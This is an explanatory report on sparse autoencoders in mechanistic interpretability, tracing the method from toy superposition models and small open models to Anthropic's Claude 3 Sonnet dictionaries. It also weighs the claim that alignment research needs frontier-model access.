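# Scaling sparse autoencoders from toy models to production language models

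## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that alignment research needs frontier models

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that people can understand. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers scaled the method from toy networks and a one-layer language model to two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Other groups then published ready-made sparse autoencoders for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

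Anthropic has argued since 2023 that important AI safety research requires access to the most capable ("frontier") models, and it gives this as a major reason for its own existence. Critics answer that smaller and openly available models are enough for most of the work. Sparse autoencoders are a good test case because researchers have applied roughly the same method to both kinds of model and can compare the results.

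### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is an *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from a running sum, called the *residual stream*, and adds the result back to it. Halfway up the stack, the residual stream contains what the earlier layers have computed about the token and its context. Most layers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons.

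Studying such a model one neuron at a time, by looking at the text that activates each neuron, often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way, since its individual coordinates have, to a first approximation, no special meaning.

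The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost-orthogonal directions. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles, but if slight overlaps are tolerable, the number that fit grows exponentially with D. The overlaps cause interference, because reading off one concept picks up a little of the others. Superposition is therefore useful only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. This seems to hold in ordinary text, where few sentences concern Hebrew script, DNA and nutrition labels all at once.

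A neuron can respond to several unrelated contexts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in one context only, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active, but the neurons still responded to unrelated contexts. This is a large part of why they chose to decompose the activations of an ordinary model after training.

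### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions in activation space, together with a rule for estimating which few of them are present in a given activation. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, and the number of entries is the *dictionary size*. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes the value of feature i as

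fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation, a vector of D numbers, and x̂ is its reconstruction. The sum runs over all F features, where F is the dictionary size and is normally much larger than D. The vector eᵢ holds the encoder weights of feature i, and the number aᵢ is its bias, which shifts the point at which the feature switches on. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector dᵢ is the feature's direction, and b is a fixed offset that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts eᵢ, aᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise the loss

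L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with total feature activity and so pushes most feature values to zero. The constant λ controls how much accuracy the network gives up for sparsity. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, so Templeton and colleagues first rescale them to an average squared length of D.

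The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, keeps the network from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, the network could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by fixing every direction at length one.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to find a compact description of activations. Its loss does not measure meaning, but researchers hope that a compact description will also be readable.

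### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose D = 2 and F = 3, and the three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length one and are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then −0.5. Suppose also that the encoder weights equal the decoder directions and all biases are zero. Each feature value is then the dot product of the input with the feature's direction, or zero if that is negative.

| Input | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
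|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2·d₁ | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5·d₁ + 0.5·d₂ | 0.25 |
| d₁ + d₂ + d₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | the zero vector | 0 |

When d₁ occurs alone, the other two directions each pick up interference of −0.5. ReLU removes it, so the reconstruction is exact. When d₁ and d₂ occur together, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5, so the autoencoder returns only half the vector. The input has length one, so the squared error is 0.25.

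Better encoder weights would not fix this for every pair. For e₁ to give d₁ a value of 1 whether d₁ appears alone, with d₂ or with d₃, it would have to be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions and small overlaps, the interference is milder but does not vanish.

In the last row, the extreme case, three equal concepts cancel completely. The activation is indistinguishable from one that contains nothing, and the squared error is zero even though every feature value is wrong. Recovering the features depends on sparsity, but even with sparse inputs, finding the exact sparsest combination is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in the crude one-step encoder, because a stronger search method might extract information that the language model itself cannot use.

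The L1 penalty makes an autoencoder slightly underestimate feature values, even without interference. For the input 2·d₁, with only the first feature active at value f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2 rather than at the true value of 2.

### Measuring a sparse autoencoder

*L0* is the average number of features active on one token. It is 1.5 over the first two inputs in the table. A low L0 makes each activation easier to read but usually makes the reconstruction worse, so comparing two sparse autoencoders means little unless their L0 is similar.

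*Variance explained* is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. The first two inputs of the example have a total squared distance of 1.5 from their mean and a total squared error of 0.25, so the variance explained is 1 − 0.25/1.5, or 83%.

*Loss recovered* measures how well a reconstruction preserves the language model's behaviour, rather than how close it is to the original activation. Researchers run the model unchanged, with the activation replaced by its reconstruction, and with the activation set to zero. If the prediction losses are L_model, L_rec and L_zero respectively, the loss recovered is (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_model). Bricken and colleagues report 79% for the main dictionary they trained on their one-layer model, so the substitution raised the loss by 21% as much as zeroing the layer did. They advise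 considerable caution about such figures, since they expect a long tail of rare features in which each further percentage point needs more features than the last. The score also depends on how much damage zeroing does. Zeroing one MLP layer leaves the rest of a deep model working, whereas zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, so a high percentage is much easier to reach for the residual stream.

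A *dead feature* is one that never activates on a large sample of text. It takes up memory and compute and explains nothing. The number of features counted as dead depends on the sample size. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens and Bricken and colleagues used 100 million, and some features that seem dead on the smaller sample would presumably activate, though rarely, on the larger one.

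None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory metric and did not find one. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a stand-in because dictionaries with low loss tended to look interpretable, but they had little confidence that it was the best choice.

*Automated interpretability* addresses the question directly, at a scale that human readers cannot manage. Bricken and colleagues adapted a procedure from earlier work on neurons, in which a language model receives passages marked with a feature's activations and writes an explanation of what the feature responds to. The model then uses only that explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, over 540 predictions per feature. Bricken and colleagues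 drew passages from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single concept if one inspects only their strongest examples. Templeton and colleagues added a simpler test of specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature fires. In this test, Claude 3 Opus rates from 0 to 3 how well the text that activates a feature fits its description. They had more trouble testing sensitivity, meaning whether the feature fires when the concept is present, and a feature could have high specificity but low sensitivity.

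*Steering* tests whether a feature affects what the model does. The experimenter sets feature i to a chosen value c while the model runs, which amounts to adding (c − fᵢ(x))·dᵢ to the activation, and watches how the output changes. This test is partly independent of the autoencoder's training, which relies on activations alone, without information about how later layers use them. If raising a supposed Arabic-script feature makes Arabic text more likely, the feature is more than a pattern in the data. Steering is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses a feature. Templeton and colleagues clamped some features to five or ten times their highest observed value, and a change that large could produce a response on the feature's theme even if the model makes little use of the feature in ordinary text.

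### The frontier-access claim

The main source for the claim is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic granted that empirical safety research might in principle be possible using only smaller models, but said this was not the case in practice. Its general premise was that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes because of sudden, unpredicted changes. It gave four reasons for needing large models. First, the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles, work only on large models. Third, researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

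The reason about how methods change with scale applies most directly to sparse autoencoders. When Bricken and colleagues published their one-layer result in October 2023, nobody knew whether the method would work on a full-sized model, and the only way to find out was to try it on one.

A footnote to the same essay matters even more for interpretability. Anthropic argued that nominal access, such as sending prompts through a paid interface, is not enough, and that work on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning required it to develop AI systems internally. Because this argument is about access to a model's internals, it would apply to a weak closed model as much as to a strong one. Anthropic also planned to do some work below the frontier, studying deception by deliberately training it into models too small to be dangerous.

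The head of a safety research group at Anthropic later wrote in *The Checklist* (2024), as a personal view, that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, which it could lose through a shortage of compute, a failed training run or a missed improvement in methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but that the models of 2026 are a "gold mine of insight".

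This is in tension with the 2023 essay. If the best models of 2023 were bacteria, then access to them was of little use for the alignment problems Amodei has in mind, and a model's usefulness for that work depends on its absolute capability, not its rank among its contemporaries. Openly available models can also cross an absolute threshold. In Anthropic's July 2026 position on open-weight models, Amodei wrote that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, and that many of the companies doing this release their weights.

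Amodei also has a reason for staying at the frontier that is unrelated to research access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argued that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices. No result about sparse autoencoders could settle whether he is right.

### The case for small and open models

Those who hold the opposing view point out that outsiders can read an open-weight model's activations, train sparse autoencoders on them, alter features and publish all of it for others to check, which no paying customer can do with a closed model. Stephen Casper, in a talk titled *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said that the benefit of such models for safety research is hard to overstate, though he stressed that they also bring risks. Amodei partly agrees. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that is valuable to researchers,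 but he disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Small models have scientific advantages too. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer because it probably has fewer features to find, its dictionaries take little compute to train, and each feature's effect on the output is close to linear and therefore easy to calculate. They also acknowledged that this simplicity makes the results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

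Some critics do not deny that the laboratories have an advantage. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives the usual reasons for working at one as frontier models, concentrated research talent and compute, and credits the laboratories with a significant share of the world's interpretability research. Its objection is that a laboratory will also use whatever it learns to make its models more powerful. This is a downside of access, and it leaves open how much the access contributes.

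### Four things that "access" can mean

A researcher at an AI lab has at least four things that an outsider may lack: a more capable model, the internals of a model that the public uses, a great deal of compute, and a staff of engineers. The claim that alignment research needs frontier models is strictly about the first, but its defenders often rely on the other three, and a researcher can have some of these advantages without the others.

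Evidence that alignment research needs *a more capable model* would be features or effects that appear in a strong model but not in weaker ones under the same method, or a failure of the method at scale that work on small models did not predict. If researchers find the same things in much weaker models, the claim fails. The comparison has to hold dictionary size fixed. Bricken and colleagues trained at most 131,072 features and Templeton and colleagues up to 34 million, so a concept found only in Claude 3 Sonnet may have needed the bigger dictionary more than the better model. If researchers reproduce a 2024 finding in a 2026 open-weight model, the newer model may be stronger than the 2024 one was. The replication would then show that outsiders can do the work, but it would be little evidence about whether the finding required a capable model.

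The internals of a deployed model matter most when the question is about that specific model, such as whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Studying an open-weight model cannot answer this, however capable that model is. Outsiders cannot check the answer either, because Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their plots. The case for working inside a frontier laboratory would be weaker if general findings came out the same on open models, or if companies gave outsiders access. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving third-party evaluators access like that of employees. If this includes activations, a researcher would not need to join the company to study its models' internals.

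The *compute* requirement is easier to estimate. Templeton and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder scales with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. A dictionary of about a million features on activations with 4,096 dimensions has some 8.6 billion weights, as many as a mid-sized language model, and it describes a single layer. If feature quality keeps improving with budget, and outsiders with small budgets keep falling short on models they can freely download, then compute is the bottleneck. Training methods that need less compute, or one well-funded group publishing dictionaries for everyone else, would be evidence against this. A grant or a government can supply compute without anyone building a frontier model.

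*Engineering staff* is the hardest of the four to isolate, since it never varies alone. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer model that is trivial by commercial standards, has 24 authors, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26. Anthropic had put a large team on the problem before it worked on a production model, so some of its lead may reflect headcount and shared tools. It would support that reading if outsiders took a long time to replicate laboratory results on models and hardware they already had. If two or three people replicated a result within months of publication, staff mattered mainly for getting it first.

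## 2022–2023: From toy models to a one-layer transformer

Sparse coding, which describes data with a few active units out of a large set, comes from research on vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a sparse coding algorithm on natural images. The units it learned resembled cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to structure at one position, orientation and scale. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they studied codes with more units than input dimensions, the case that matters for superposition. Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the method to a transformer language model, fitting a single dictionary to the residual stream at all layers.

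### Superposition in a network small enough to check

Nobody had clearly shown that neural networks use superposition until a team from Anthropic and Harvard built one that did. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made up the features themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

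h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the network. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance that the researchers chose.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

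Suppose a network must store two equally important features in a single number, and each is active with probability p = 1 − S, where S is the sparsity. It can keep x₁ and always guess the average for x₂, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store the difference x₁ − x₂, reading a positive value as x₁ and a negative value as x₂. This is exact unless both features are active at once, and the expected error is p²/3. Storing the difference is better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about nine times smaller. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances, and saw the best arrangement switch abruptly rather than gradually.

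Elhage and colleagues found that a small network could compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons responded to one feature and others to many, as researchers also see in real networks. They found this encouraging but thought the neat geometry might be peculiar to the toy model. Mathematicians were still developing the theory in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). By then, other researchers had reopened the question of how much superposition explains in real models.

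Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research wrote their own code and reproduced the main plots from an early draft. The two at OpenAI found this surprisingly easy. The networks were so small that access to a lab's models and compute gave no advantage.

Applying the idea to real models looked much harder. Elhage and colleagues considered finding the feature directions of an ordinary model after it had been trained. For a large language model, they expected this to mean factoring a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into something perhaps a thousand times larger.

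### Recovering known features from synthetic data

Three months later, a simple version of that option worked on synthetic data. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), of the AI safety company Conjecture, drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, with each direction representing a feature. They added a few directions together at a time to make fake activations, with some features more common than others and some tending to occur together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these sums without giving it the directions.

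To score the result, they matched each true direction with the most similar learned one and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. Nearly perfect recovery was possible with dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features and across an almost tenfold range of L1 penalties. This surprised them, since the loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, and an autoencoder might have done well on both with the wrong directions.

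The true features of a real model are unknown, so Sharkey and his coauthors looked for two signs that had accompanied success on the synthetic data. Dead features had begun to appear once the dictionary was too large, and dictionaries of different sizes had agreed on their features. In a six-layer language model, they saw no dead features even in the largest dictionary, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. They took this as very weak evidence that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream might have more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because people read too much into it, and he strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

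Conjecture kept its code private, but outsiders rewrote it, reproduced the synthetic result and released their version with *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023). Trenton Bricken also reproduced the result at Anthropic, which had run the superposition experiments and had been exploring sparse autoencoders as one approach among several. Bricken and colleagues later credited Sharkey's team with the decision to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic eventually scaled.

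### Small open models

In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two language models that anyone could download. The five researchers, who included Sharkey, were affiliated with EleutherAI (a non-profit that trains open models), MATS (a training programme for alignment researchers), the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. They studied the models' residual streams, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions respectively. A training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

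Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per layer by automated interpretability, in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions and GPT-3.5 used them to predict activations. In early layers, the features scored far above individual dimensions, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The lead shrank with depth, and by layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well. In the final layer, the features had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoders were worse there or whether late features are harder to describe from input text alone, since many are best explained by their effect on the output. Half of the test passages were ones that activated the feature strongly, which raised the scores. With random passages only, scores fell considerably, though the features stayed ahead.

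Cunningham and colleagues ran a test that did not rely on descriptions. They used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ___", where the model has to name the other person mentioned earlier. They took feature values from a sentence with a different name and copied them, a few at a time, into the run on the original sentence. Changing a small number of features moved the model's predictions towards the name from the other sentence more efficiently than changing the same number of principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparsity.

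However, replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is an increase of about 0.47 in average loss per token. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons.

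### Four thousand features in a one-layer model

Anthropic's paper appeared weeks later and studied the MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of public text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis covers one with 4,096.

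Features became visibly sharper with more training data. Reviving dead features also mattered. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues looked for features that had not fired for 12,500 steps and reset each one to point toward an activation that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, 168 features were still dead at the end and 292 more fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their scores, so the results below describe only the remaining 89% of the dictionary.

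One of the paper's authors scored features and neurons by hand without knowing which was which. Scores went up to 14, with higher scores for confident, specific explanations that matched both the text that activated the feature or neuron and the tokens it made more likely. In a separate test, Claude used a description of a feature or neuron to guess which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely.

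| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median human score, out of 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Median accuracy in guessing promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 74% | 53% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second transformer | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The median neuron scored 0, which means that the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about it. Only one annotator scored the 162 features and neurons, but the gap between the two groups is too wide for that to matter much.

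The automated scores for predicting activations are harder to trust. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroys everything it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The shuffled model's features got a *higher* median score than the trained model's. Many of them fired on one particular token every time, which is easy to describe and predict. The trained model's features scored higher with human raters, and also in automated scoring once single-token features were excluded. A high automated score can therefore reflect the input text more than anything the model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) returned to this problem.

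### One feature through all the tests

Bricken and colleagues examined a few features much more closely, choosing ones whose meaning a computer program could check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active.

The feature doesn't fire on all Arabic text. In one sample, it didn't fire on the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic feature did. Over 40 million tokens, the first feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's estimate of whether the text was Arabic.

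Bricken and colleagues found evidence that the model uses the feature. When they set it to zero while the model read Arabic text, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also fixed it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the model produced text that fitted the Arabic interpretation.

No single neuron matches the feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of what activates it. The feature's direction combines at least 27 neurons, so someone studying neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

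### Feature splitting

Several other features resembled the Arabic feature. The number of similar features grows with the size of the dictionary, an effect Bricken and colleagues called *feature splitting*. A dictionary of 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more.

Of the three base64 features, one responds to letters and another to digits. This split reflects how the text is tokenized. Two neighbouring digits would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is a clue that the next token is not a digit. The third feature was puzzling until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Researchers would be unlikely to look for that distinction, but the method could find it because it does not start from a list of concepts.

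In one of the larger dictionaries, "the" split into more than a hundred features for different contexts, such as mathematical writing. Bricken and colleagues saw two possible reasons. The model itself may treat these cases separately, because different words tend to follow "the" in a physics paper than elsewhere, and a single feature for "the" in physics predicts them more sharply than a "the" feature added to a physics feature. Or the L1 penalty may cause the splitting, since it is lower for one active feature than for two. They leaned towards the first explanation, at least in part, but had not settled the question.

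Elhage and colleagues had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception. If the list keeps changing and getting longer as the dictionary grows, it is unclear what a complete list would be. Bricken and colleagues were less concerned. They suggested that a small dictionary gives a usable summary of a larger one, so finding the exact number of features may be unnecessary.

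### The same features in a second transformer

To test whether features were accidents of training, Bricken and colleagues trained another one-layer transformer on the same text from a different random starting point and gave it its own autoencoder. The Arabic feature had a counterpart there with a correlation of 0.91, and the medians in the table show that close matches were common. Both transformers had the same design and were trained on the same text, so the agreement shows that the result is repeatable but is weaker evidence that other kinds of model share these features. Bricken and colleagues also pointed to similar features in earlier work on other models, including a German feature and several for particular regions of the world.

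Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the core experiment on an open one-layer model before the paper came out and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. He published two trained autoencoders and a tutorial. More than half of his features fired very rarely, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction, which he could not interpret. His work showed that one person could reproduce the main finding, although the more elaborate tests had taken a large team.

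### What researchers expected from scaling

Conjecture's team warned that the method might take more compute than training the largest models, while Cunningham and colleagues called it scalable and noted that it had used orders of magnitude less compute than training the Pythia models. Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how many features a model needs per dimension. A standard transformer layer of width D has roughly 12D² weights, and an autoencoder with R features per dimension has 2RD². A single autoencoder on the residual stream therefore has more weights than an L-layer model, excluding vocabulary tables, once R exceeds 6L, or 36 for a six-layer model. Cunningham and colleagues used R = 2 for their main comparison, while Conjecture's guess of 100,000 features in 256 dimensions implies R of about 390.

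Bricken and colleagues had evidence that scaling would take a lot of compute. Their largest dictionary has about 134 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the MLP block it describes. It recovered 94.5% of the loss, against 79% for the main dictionary, and larger dictionaries were still revealing rarer features. They calculated that a dictionary for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would need some 20 billion weights. Capturing rare features might also require training the autoencoder on a large part of the model's training text. They concluded that much of the field's progress would now depend on a hard engineering problem of a kind that frontier laboratories know well. This is a reason to devote compute and engineers to the problem, and it would apply equally to a large open-weight model.

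Besides cost, they named three obstacles. They had no reliable measure of feature quality, no scaling laws to predict how large a dictionary a bigger model would need, and no way to turn millions of feature descriptions into an understanding of the whole model.

Studying a one-layer transformer could not establish whether the method works on concepts that a model builds up and uses over many layers, because a feature in such a model acts almost directly on the next token. The results from Pythia's later layers gave some reason for doubt. Earlier researchers had found neurons for emotions in a model trained on images and text. Bricken and colleagues found nothing clearly similar, perhaps because their model was too weak to have such features. Testing this required a more capable model, such as Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released in July 2023 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

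## May 2024: The Claude 3 Sonnet runs

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on the company's interpretability site, and they posted it on arXiv in May 2026. They had trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in the fine-tuned version that customers were using at the time.

The autoencoders take their input from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also adds up the output of every earlier layer, so it should contain concepts that several of those layers compute jointly. Templeton and colleagues also expected to find Sonnet's more abstract concepts there. The training text resembled part of Sonnet's own training data, but included no images and none of the user-assistant conversations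 on which Anthropic fine-tunes its models.

| Dictionary size | Share of dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 (1M) | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 (4M) | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 (34M) | about 65% | about 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Burget noted in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* that the usual rule of thumb had been 20 to 100 active features, so these dictionaries used more features per activation than people were used to.

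The dead features were surprising given Anthropic's earlier results. A month before, members of the same team had reported in the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that under 1% of their features were dead. They had trained dictionaries with several million features "without issues" on transformers of various sizes, and had stopped resetting dead features because there were so few. On Sonnet, a third of the features in the 4M dictionary were dead, and a dictionary eight times larger had only 4.3 times as many live features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to help. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) soon described a method that leaves very few dead features, which suggests that the problem was the training recipe and not Sonnet.

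### Dividing compute between features and training steps

A run of this size takes too much compute to tune by trial and error, so Anthropic's researchers tried many settings on small runs and extrapolated. The April update describes such a study on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues used the same approach for Sonnet.

Since the compute C is proportional to the number of features F times the number of training steps S, a given C can pay for a large dictionary trained briefly or a small one trained for longer, and some split gives the lowest loss. Templeton and colleagues found that this lowest loss falls approximately as a power law in C. The best F and the best S also grow as power laws:

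F ∝ C^α and S ∝ C^(1−α)

The exponents add up to 1 because F × S is proportional to C. At the tested budgets, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so α is a little above one half. If α were 0.6, for example, then with 32 times the compute one would train 8 times as many features for 4 times as many steps.

They used this analysis to set the number of steps for the 34M run. They found that the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls as a power law with compute, and they extrapolated that trend to the larger runs.

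All of this predicts only the training loss. According to the April update, the link between low loss and useful features is imperfect and might break down at a large enough scale.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature, from the 34M dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In the specificity test, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 of its activations. Strong activations were consistently on text about the bridge. Some weaker ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

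The feature also responds to the bridge in other languages and in pictures. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example they show, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also fired on photographs of the bridge. Because the autoencoder was trained only on text, this is good evidence that the link between text and images comes from Sonnet itself.

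The researchers steered the model by changing a feature's value at every token. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Anthropic ran a public demonstration of the steered model, *Golden Gate Claude*, for 24 hours that week. Interesting results usually required values outside a feature's normal range, but values around a hundred times the maximum typically made the model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

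*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by an outside researcher, objects to the feature's name. By Anthropic's own ratings, the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge, so the name describes only the feature's stronger activations. Templeton and colleagues had argued that weak activations matter less because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair defence of the steering results, but it is less helpful for tracing how Sonnet computes an answer. Later layers may well use the weak activations too, in which case the name would be misleading.

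Sensitivity was a bigger problem. In the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to four concepts from the paper: the bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. The bridge came up too rarely to study. For the other three, the features the paper had highlighted did not fire at all in most passages that were clearly about the concept. For example, the brain-science feature did not fire on an academic passage about how nerve fibres regrow after injury.

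Other features fired on some of the missed passages, including one that seems to fire mainly on text very close to the word "brain". Anthropic suggested that a family of features may together represent a broad concept, but could not explain every clear instance this way. Anyone using one of these features to detect its concept would have missed most of the relevant text.

### Code errors and addition

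To look for more sophisticated concepts, Templeton and colleagues turned to computer code, where it is easy to say exactly what is correct. A feature in the 1M dictionary fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python function. It also fired on the same mistake in programs written in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. The feature responded to faults unrelated to spelling as well, including division by zero and invalid function inputs.

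Steering the code error feature to three times its maximum activation made Sonnet produce an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, Sonnet responded to a faulty program with the result the program would have given without the fault. When the input also ended with a prompt for a new line of code, the same negative steering made Sonnet rewrite the function correctly, although this depended on details of the input.

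These results are more convincing than the bridge demonstration, in which the subject may simply have been forced on the model. To give the right output for a broken program, Sonnet has to work out what the program was meant to do, so the feature is likely part of how the model detects that something is wrong.

Another feature from the 1M dictionary fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It also fires on a function that only calls another function that adds, but not on a function that multiplies. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to five times its maximum activation and asked what a multiplying function returns for 1 and 2, Sonnet's output was 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

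### Features, neurons and neighbouring features

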